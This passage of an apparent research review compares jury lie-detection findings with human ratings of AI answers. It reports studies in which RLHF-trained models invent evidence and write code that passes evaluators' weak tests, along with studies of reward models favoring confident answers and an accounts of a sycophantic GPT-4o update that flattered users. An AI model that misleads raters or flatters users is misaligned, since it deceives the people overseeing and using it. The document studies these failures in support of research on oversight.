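| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowd ranked long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the wrong answer should win about 58% of the time. The experts ranked the short correct answers 137 points higher, so the correct answer should win about 69% of the time. The experts also much preferred ungrammatical answers with correct facts to polished ones with major errors, whereas the crowd rated the two about equally. GPT-4 penalized bad grammar more than major factual errors, and it ranked long answers with several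 minor errors above short correct ones.

This is good evidence that some human raters accept errors that others catch, but weaker evidence that expertise explains the difference. The "experts" were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, not specialists in the subjects, and Wu and Aji chose questions that needed no special knowledge. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They took about two minutes per comparison on average, while crowd workers could submit each verdict after 20 seconds, so the experts may simply have read more carefully.

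Carelessness could also explain why the crowd's scores are so close together. If some workers click at random, the versions' scores move closer together, whether or not the other workers rely on style. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of .08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers who voted on SciArena seem less swayed by length and citations than the general public, which also fits the idea that expertise helps. But SciArena showed all answers in a standard format, and its visitors asked different questions from those on other sites. Either could have weakened the effect of style, even if the voters' expertise made no difference.

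Experts and ordinary users can also disagree for good reasons. When three experts judged 100 comparisons from Search Arena, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for, so a user may reject a correct answer because it doesn't meet their need.

None of these studies had specialists and crowd workers rate the same technical answers, with known errors and equal time to check them. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the specialists' advantage comes from knowledge and how much from taking more care.

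## What happens when models are trained on these ratings?

Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers. If raters therefore tend to choose assertive answers, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers higher, and RLHF will make the AI model write more of them, whether or not they are right more often.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. $R^*$ is whether an answer is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is whether a rater with limited time approves it, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of the rater's verdict. Developers want a higher $R^*$, but training raises $R^{\text{train}}$. If only $R^{\text{train}}$ rises, people can still see that the answers are bad and reject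 them. If $R^{\text{human}}$ rises as well, the people checking the model will think it has improved.

### How training amplifies a preference

The RLHF objective, which weighs reward against drift from the starting model, has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are assertive and half are cautious, both kinds are right equally often, and raters choose the assertive answer over the cautious one 55% of the time. That preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The share of assertive answers rises from 50% to 88%, while the share of correct answers stays the same.

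Real training only approximates this solution. Still, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats style as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does, and points to modern models' heavy use of lists, line breaks and emojis.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, under the ideal solution, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. If training pressure is weak, this means that answers with the feature get a higher average reward than answers without it. There is little to amplify if the starting model almost always or almost never produces the feature.

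Assertive answers can win most votes and still get a lower average reward than the answers they are compared with. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% in the tenth, where the assertive answer contains an obvious error. They win 54% of all votes. But winning 60% corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.4, and winning 1% to a deficit of about 4.6, so their average reward is slightly lower. A few errors that nearly every rater notices can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for style.

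### An experiment with paid evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote Python code to solve a problem. The researchers had the right answers to the reading questions from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests to check each program.

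The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at .59, almost as closely as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (.63).

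The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The 10 programming evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned between $1 for a confident mistake and $9 for a confident correct judgment. Both groups judged answers that the model gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written them.

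| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false acceptance figures compare the same questions before and after training, counting only those the model got wrong both times. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

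Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and 90% of programmers, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

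Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more persuasive. For a question about open-access journals, the trained version made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". It also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot. This fits the finding that people tend to believe internally consistent statements.

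Incorrect programs from the trained model often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators couldn't follow the code, so they relied more on tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

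Only part of this is style. A consistent argument can mislead by how it reads, but an invented statistic is a false claim that a reader with enough time could check against the passage.

### Was the setup realistic?

The main published criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models received no passage, so they had no way to recognize the right answer. When they reran the original training, the reading model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

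They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the finding that RLHF doesn't improve correctness on the reading task. It is less informative about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, and a model that is right 72% of the time could still defend its wrong answers more convincingly than before. They also found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems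 explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose. They argue that real raters can't check a long document for every answer, and that shortened inputs are common in training. Their reply appears in a section of *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a longer version of the critique. The argument has some force, since a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who never opens the source. But the original paper doesn't mention these choices, and they make the reading task an extreme case in which the reward can hardly depend on correctness, so the programming result is better evidence.

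Even there, the models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The time limit was especially tight for the readers, because the average passage was about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

### Does preference training make models overconfident?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate answers higher when they express confidence. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the other, even when the answer was bad.

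The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on six sets of questions with two ways of prompting. They conclude that ordinary RLHF harms calibration, but for Llama 3, one of their two models, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy rose in all nine, which narrows the gap for a model that nearly always states high confidence. When they asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, the error rose in 9 of 12 comparisons. This makes sense, because a reward model can't reward a high confidence score unless the answers include one.

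Lamparth and colleagues found that RLHF with a length penalty made a model overconfident, but the same RLHF without the penalty left its stated confidence unchanged. So preference training can raise stated confidence, but it doesn't always.

Researchers agree more about the probabilities that models assign to their answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), these are generally well calibrated after initial training on text, but later training makes them significantly worse. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) attribute this decline to reinforcement learning, which keeps moving probability toward whatever earns more reward, so a small advantage can end in near certainty. Training on example texts instead pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. When the researchers took a model already trained with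 reinforcement learning and trained it further on correct examples, its average calibration error fell from .163 to .034.

Models can become overconfident in this way without human ratings. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of answers chosen for correctness. When checking its work, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors before training and about 45% afterwards. A model's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that its raters liked confident answers.

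### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Raters can also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

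Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where reward models favored it and less common on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers thus makes a model flatter users on some questions and answer more truthfully on others. They suspect, but haven't tested, that ratings favor agreement most when the rater also wrote the prompt, since that person may share the mistake in it.

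Users who rate a chatbot's replies to their own messages are in that position. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

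According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

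OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both depended on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it even when user trials look good.

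This is strong evidence that the loop can affect a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often training on paid raters' feedback does the same. Paid raters have less personal interest in the answers than users do.

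### Training on answers that a program can check

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on $R^*$. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the other rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they weren't sure, because the training had rewarded right answers without making the arguments more convincing.

A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether the explanation is blunt or polished, so persuasive writing doesn't raise the reward. But automatic checks can be incomplete. The reward that produced Wen's misleading programs was also automatic, and it differed from $R^*$ only in using two easy tests instead of the full set. How closely the reward tracks correctness matters more than whether a person or a program gives it.

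Rewarding only correctness has a drawback of its own. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth more than "I don't know", and a hedge earns nothing. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that such training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a remedy, which has the model state a confidence $q$ and subtracts a penalty for miscalibration. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

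$$c - (q - c)^2$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of .36 if its stated confidence is 60%, but only .20 if its stated confidence is 100%. In the experiments, training with this reward improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary training for correctness made calibration worse.

Training on checkable answers has become the dominant method for reasoning models, according to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that developers still use learned rewards for open-ended answers, partial credit and most alignment work, and that these rewards pick up irrelevant features such as length. A model can be trained both ways. OpenAI, for instance, combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety with a measure of whether users like the answers, and has to decide how much weight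 to give each.

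## Which findings about witnesses carry over to AI answers, and which do not?

Research on witnesses can't apply unchanged to models that learn from ratings, because witnesses aren't trained on jurors' ratings of their draft answers. The findings about honest mistakes and misplaced confidence carry over best. Those about lying carry over only in part, and those about faces and voices hardly matter to someone reading text.

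### Mistakes and lies

Most wrong AI answers are closer to an honest eyewitness's mistake than to a lie, so the eyewitness experiments fit them better than the lie-detection experiments do. An eyewitness's confidence is most informative at the first lineup, before feedback and rehearsal, but jurors mostly see it later. Similarly, raters mostly see a model's explanation rather than the probability it assigned to its answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, that probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of the explanations could.

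Training makes the comparison with mistaken eyewitnesses less exact. Training on ratings favors wording that raters approve, whereas a mistaken eyewitness hasn't chosen from many drafts the one most likely to sway a jury. After such training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers. A wrong answer can therefore be well suited to persuading people, as a lie is, even without any intent behind it. The eyewitness studies are still the better guide overall, but they probably understate how convincing an AI's mistakes can become.

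### Reading instead of watching

Manner may still affect people who rate AI answers, even though people who read a transcript judged honesty about as well as people who watched. Text carries style cues such as assertiveness, which students studied by Pulford and colleagues conveyed well enough by instant message to persuade each other.

A transcript still preserves a witness's false starts and half-finished sentences. A model's answer rarely has any, whether it is right or wrong. So raters lose little by not seeing a speaker, but reading an answer does not keep its style from misleading them.

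### Hedges, details and length

Hedging signals error in AI answers about as weakly as sounding uncertain signals lying in people. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged, with phrases such as "I think", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These rates give a correlation of about .18 between hedging and being wrong.

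Of all the answers, 44% were wrong, compared with 64% of the hedged ones, so a hedge multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2. If only 5% of answers were wrong, a hedge with the same ratio would raise the chance of an error to about 10%. The absence of a hedge is less informative, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. Hedges also did not reliably mark guesses. When a question lacked a key detail, about a third of the responses were requests for it or refusals to answer. But wrong answers to these questions were hedged only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%). The models ran with little or no reasoning, so other settings might give different rates.

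Detail is a weak sign that a person is telling the truth. One plausible reason is that inventing details takes effort and risks contradiction. A model can produce a date, a page number and a quotation with almost no effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes a similar problem in hiring on the job site Freelancer.com, where writing a cover letter used to be a signal because it took time, and language models threaten that signal by making letters quick to write. In earlier lie-detection research, people who judged statements by their detail alone were 65–70% accurate, but Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that human judgments fell to chance once a language model had reworded the lies. Details in an AI answer are still useful as things to check, but their presence is poor evidence that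 the answer is right.

The link between length and people's judgments differs most between the two settings. In Hartwig and Bond's data, longer statements seemed only slightly more honest (a correlation of −.12 with judged deception), and length had almost no connection with actual lying (−.04). But Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that length was the strongest of 12 text features in predicting people's ratings of AI answers. They analyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023, comparing answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the other features held constant.

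Part of this difference arises because these participants rated overall quality, and a longer reply may be more useful without being more honest. However, they also judged how factual and informative their preferred answer was, and longer answers did slightly better on that too. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of how specific an answer is, barely mattered. Since the analysis didn't measure correctness, it can't establish whether the cues that went with people's ratings were valid.

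People who judge lies seem not to know which cues they use. People who rate AI answers may know a little more, at least about how length affects their ratings. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their general priorities, such as how much they valued factual answers, didn't predict that weight.

Replacing the rater with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether reviews were truthful. After the later stages of training, they all treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had almost no validity (.03). They also ignored the most valid single cue, first-person pronouns (−.33).

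When people judge whether someone is lying, they mostly rely on cues that point the right way but give them too much weight. When Hartwig and Bond divided judges' reliance on every cue by 2.77, only one cue still differed significantly from its actual link to lying. This pattern may not carry over to AI answers. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, although these had more errors than the cautious ones. The researchers set the tone with a hidden instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how tone and accuracy go together in ordinary answers. It does show that a developer's choice of style can reverse the direction in which a cue points, which no one can do to witnesses in general.

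### How training can make a cue useless

The lens model makes the cost of a failing cue easy to calculate. Suppose a rater relies on one cue, a sure tone, and everything else that affects the rater's judgment is unrelated to correctness. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{validity} \times \text{utilization}$$

If utilization is .6 and validity is .2, accuracy is .12. If validity falls to 0 and the rater's habits stay the same, accuracy falls to 0, though the rater may feel just as certain as before.

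Training on ratings could cause this by making wrong answers sound as sure as right ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and a sure tone appears in 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a validity of .2. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer a sure tone whether or not the answer is right. If this preference makes the reward for a sure tone 0.2 higher, as in the earlier example, the ideal RLHF solution multiplies the odds of a sure tone by about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

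| Stage | Right answers that sound sure | Wrong answers that sound sure | Validity | Accuracy if utilization stays at .6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | .20 | .12 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 92% | 83% | .13 | .08 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 99% | 97% | .05 | .03 |

The table leaves out any reward for being right, to isolate the effect of tone. Real training might preserve the cue if raters caught and penalized confident errors often enough.

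Holding utilization at .6 is also a simplification. A cue that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in ratings, so its measured utilization would eventually fall too. The harm would then be that raters trust all answers more.

People can also stop relying on a cue that has lost its value. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labor platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. The correlation fell immediately, with a larger drop among experienced employers, and employers relied more on work histories instead. Raters might adapt too, but they often never learn whether an answer was right, whereas employers can see how a new worker performs.

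### Four differences between experiments and trials

Wellborn considers four features of trials that most lie-detection experiments lack: context, cross-examination, deliberation and preparation. He concludes that together they probably make demeanor less useful. Each has some counterpart in rating AI answers, but not all of these counterparts make the rater's task harder.

Wellborn thinks that a succession of witnesses, arranged by opposing sides, makes it harder for jurors to process any one witness's manner. A rater comparing two AI answers has a simpler and often more helpful context. If one answer dates an event to 1959 and the other to 1971, at least one is wrong, and the rater can see what to check. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because models that learned from similar text can share a mistake.

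A rater can look up a date given in an AI answer. Jurors usually can't check testimony this way, because judges normally forbid them to do their own research and no reference book records what happened in a dark parking lot. This is the largest difference between the two jobs, but it matters only if raters do check. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers missed many errors despite instructions to check.

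Raters who get only a fixed answer and a form can't cross-examine the model. Visitors to some leaderboards can send a follow-up, and asking for a source or a calculation may expose an error. Just challenging the answer is a poorer test. Wellborn quotes the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who wondered whether cross-examination more often defeats the honest but timid witness than the dishonest one. A model that has learned to agree with users may likewise abandon a correct answer when they object.

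Wellborn doubts that a jury detects lies better than its individual members do, because even a juror who is very good at it couldn't explain a hunch well enough to persuade the others. That argument is weaker for people who rate AI answers, since a rater who looks up a date in an answer and finds the correct one can show the other raters the source.

Most rating projects don't use this advantage, because they combine separate verdicts without discussion. Voting cancels out individual mistakes but strengthens a bias the raters share. If each rater has a 55% chance of preferring a wrong but assertive answer, a majority of 101 independent raters will prefer it about 84% of the time.

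**Preparation.** Lawyers coach witnesses based on their own ideas of what jurors find honest, and Wellborn notes that some of this coaching probably fails or backfires. Training on ratings is much more systematic. It uses a record of what raters chose, tests huge numbers of answers against a model of their preferences, and changes how the AI answers everyone. Of the four comparisons, this one gives the strongest reason to expect style to mislead raters more than demeanor misleads jurors.

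### Raters who know less than the model

Eyewitness research has no good counterpart to a rater who can't follow the AI's answer. Jurors who hear an eyewitness didn't see the crime, but they understand what it means to see a face. A rater who can't follow a calculation in quantum field theory is more like a juror listening to an expert witness.

Even specialists now have this problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems using web search and other tools.

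The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the corrections each of those answers was right. Style can't explain the mistaken marks, because the grading depended on final numerical answers. The mistakes were also easier to find than they would be in essay ratings, where there is no mismatched number to prompt a second look.

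Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, an expert's answer key is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and the key will disagree on about 7% of questions, and the model will be right in about 71% of those disagreements. Training the model to match the key would therefore teach it the key's mistakes.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed questions, taken from widely used tests, on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. In three test sets drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the answer key or the grader in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. One automatic grader penalized a correct answer for its form, much as a person might. It gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent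 $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

In these three sets, the reviewers examined only answers that graders had rejected, so the results show how often graders wrongly reject answers, not how often they wrongly accept them. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is better evidence on false acceptance. A rater who can't judge an answer's substance can rely on little except a few simple checks and how the answer reads. Demeanor research should therefore become more relevant as models become more capable than their raters, unless developers find other ways to check the answers.

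### The case against the comparison

Lie detection may be a bad model for rating AI answers, because it is an unusually hard kind of judgment. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of other kinds of judgment, in which people's judgments correlated with the truth at .56 on average, compared with .21 for lies. Doctors judging symptoms and managers judging job candidates don't usually face someone who is trying to remove the clues. If rating AI answers resembles those tasks, the lie studies give too pessimistic a picture of it. Raters can also read the claim itself and often know enough to check it. Their preference for clear presentation is also partly a legitimate judgment of quality.

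This is a serious objection, and existing measurements allow a rough test of it. If right and wrong answers are equally common and people's confidence in each follows a normal curve, a correlation of .56 corresponds to an AUC of about .83, and .21 to about .62. People who read AI explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had an AUC of about .59 to .60, so they were no better at spotting wrong answers than people are at spotting lies.

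But most of those readers lacked specialist knowledge, and the ones judging trivia couldn't look anything up. The comparison with witnesses fits such raters well, but it fits poorly when a rater knows the subject or has time to open a reliable source. The "experts" in Wu and Aji's study clearly preferred short correct answers to long ones with major errors, a result that could not have been predicted from the research on demeanor.

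## Do warnings, instructions and training make judges and raters more accurate?

The easiest way to make people rely less on style is to warn them about it. Courts could do this in every jury trial, but most American judges invite jurors to watch the witness instead. Bennett (2015), then a federal trial judge in Iowa, complained that judges using standard instructions on demeanor seldom do more than ask jurors to observe "the manner of the witness", without explaining what to make of it. The main exception is eyewitness identification, where several state supreme courts have drawn on psychological research to write better instructions. For other testimony, Bennett proposed a model instruction in plain English on both memory and demeanor.

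*Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) describes how directions to jurors about demeanor vary elsewhere. Scotland's standard direction of 2021 let jurors consider witnesses' body language along with the content of their evidence. In England and Wales, the 2020 handbook for judges suggested telling jurors not to take so many notes that they miss a witness's demeanor. Model directions in Canada and the Australian state of Victoria are more cautious. They add that testifying is stressful and that "looks can be deceiving", but they leave jurors to work out which looks deceive.

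Chalmers and colleagues also recorded how jurors use demeanor. They showed 863 members of the public an hour-long film of an assault or rape trial and had them deliberate in 64 juries for up to 90 minutes. Every jury discussed the content of the testimony, 54 also discussed its delivery, and 48 mentioned body language. Twenty-four of the 32 rape juries discussed how emotional a witness seemed, compared with three of the 32 assault juries. The researchers want judges to stop presenting demeanor as reliable and to caution jurors about it. That seems sensible, but they didn't give any of the juries such a warning, so their experiment can't show whether it would work.

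### Judges' changing views

Some English judges have grown more skeptical of demeanor evidence. Lord Bingham argued against trusting demeanor in a 1985 essay, and Leggatt (2022), in *Would you believe it?*, found more than 50 judgments that cite it. Bingham relied on courtroom experience because few experiments existed then, while Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, relies on the experiments. He argues that centuries of judicial practice can't establish that demeanor helps to reveal lies, because that is a factual claim.

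Other judges still disagree. In July 2022, two judges of the Family Court each had to decide whether a father had injured his baby. One cited Bingham and Leggatt on the danger of inferring honesty from demeanor. A few days later, the other appears to have given substantial weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable". At the family law conference where Leggatt spoke that October, 85% of about 200 people said demeanor may offer important information about a witness's honesty. The organizers took the poll before the lecture, so it doesn't show whether the evidence changed anyone's mind.

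Judges also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Appeal courts rarely review findings about credibility (Denault, 2020, *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*), and in several jurisdictions judges don't have to take evidence-based training on the subject. Some get bad training instead. For a few years, judges in Quebec heard talks from promoters of "synergology", a supposed method of decoding body language that has no support in peer-reviewed research.

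### Better discrimination or general skepticism?

A warning may make jurors better at telling good testimony from bad, or it may just make them believe less of everything. Only the first improves discrimination, which the statistic $d'$ measures. Suppose a rater of AI answers rejects 40% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 20% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The table compares these rates with two hypothetical outcomes of a warning.

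| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | Accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 60% | 76% |
| More skeptical | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | 61.5% | 60% |
| Better at discriminating | 63% | 20% | 1.17 | 71.5% | 78% |

The skeptical rater catches many more errors but also rejects twice as many right answers, and is much less accurate overall if most answers are right. Counting only the errors caught would hide this loss. Skepticism can still be worthwhile when most answers are wrong, or when accepting a wrong dosage would do far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

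People also differ more in how skeptical they are than in how well they tell lies from truths. Leggatt cites a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, who compared the highest and lowest scorers within each lie-detection study. The gap in accuracy averaged about 44 percentage points, almost exactly what chance would produce if everyone had the same ability. The gap in how often people believed the speakers averaged about 50 points, compared with the 36 expected by chance.

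In one experiment, students and police investigators judged ten prison inmates' confessions, half of which were invented for the study. The investigators were more confident than the students and more inclined to judge the inmates guilty. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that half the confessions were false. This removed the investigators' tendency to judge inmates guilty but didn't make them more accurate. The instruction was about the base rate, not demeanor, so a warning about particular cues might work differently. But if the remaining cues are weak, jurors who abandon the ones they were warned about will have little to replace them with.

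### Training people to detect lies

Training can have the same problem. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, found that training and experience didn't make people better at telling lies from truth, but seemed to make them more likely to answer "deceit". In two experiments reported in *Training to detect what?*, Masip, Alonso and colleagues (2008) taught people useless cues. Participants who learned supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those who learned supposed signs of truth called more statements true. Blair (2006), in *From the Field*, reports that even small changes to police training can affect officers' bias.

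On average, training makes people somewhat better at detecting deception. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, so a trained person would outscore an untrained one about 59% of the time. Accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths, which isn't reliably different from zero. Trainees probably learned to tell lies from truths somewhat better, because suspicion alone should have lowered their accuracy on truths. However, only 11 of the experiments reported lies and truths separately, and the results for truths varied widely.

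What the trainers taught made a large difference:

| Content of training | Experiments | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| Face, body and voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Feedback on whether each judgment was right | 4 | 0.19 |

The advantage of teaching people to analyze words fits the evidence that words carry most of the usable information. But most of the programs on words taught signs of truth, while the other programs taught signs of lying, so it is hard to tell which difference produced the advantage. The gain from feedback fell to 0.06 without one unusually successful experiment. Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback did little because trainees learned whether they were right but not which cues they should have used.

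Practice examples made no apparent difference, and sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. The experiments compared also differed in other ways, so these results are only a rough guide to designing a course. The estimate of the overall gain may also be somewhat too high, since published experiments reported larger effects than unpublished ones (0.37 versus 0.20).

Courses on "micro-expressions", brief facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden emotions, look particularly unpromising. Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, describe a test that included videos of real high-stakes liars. People trained to read micro-expressions scored below chance, as did people given bogus training or none. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that courts can safely disregard nonverbal signs of lying.

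Experience may even make people rely more on demeanor. Leggatt describes experiments in which Levine chose recordings of speakers whose manner either matched or contradicted their honesty. When it matched, one group of U.S. government agents trained in lie detection was right 96% of the time. But liars who seemed honest fooled the most experienced agents 85% of the time. Levine chose recordings in which manner was either very helpful or very misleading, so neither figure measures how well agents would judge ordinary speakers.

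### Using one good cue

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, asked people to use only one cue, the amount of detail in a statement, instead of teaching them many. In two of their nine studies, 338 people read short accounts in which students said what they had been doing on campus. Some of the students were lying and had just stolen an exam in a staged theft. Participants who judged honesty using any cues they liked, on a scale from −100 to 100, gave true statements an average of 27 and false ones 25. Others, who didn't know that anyone was lying, scored only how detailed the statements were, and gave the true ones 37 and the false ones 15.

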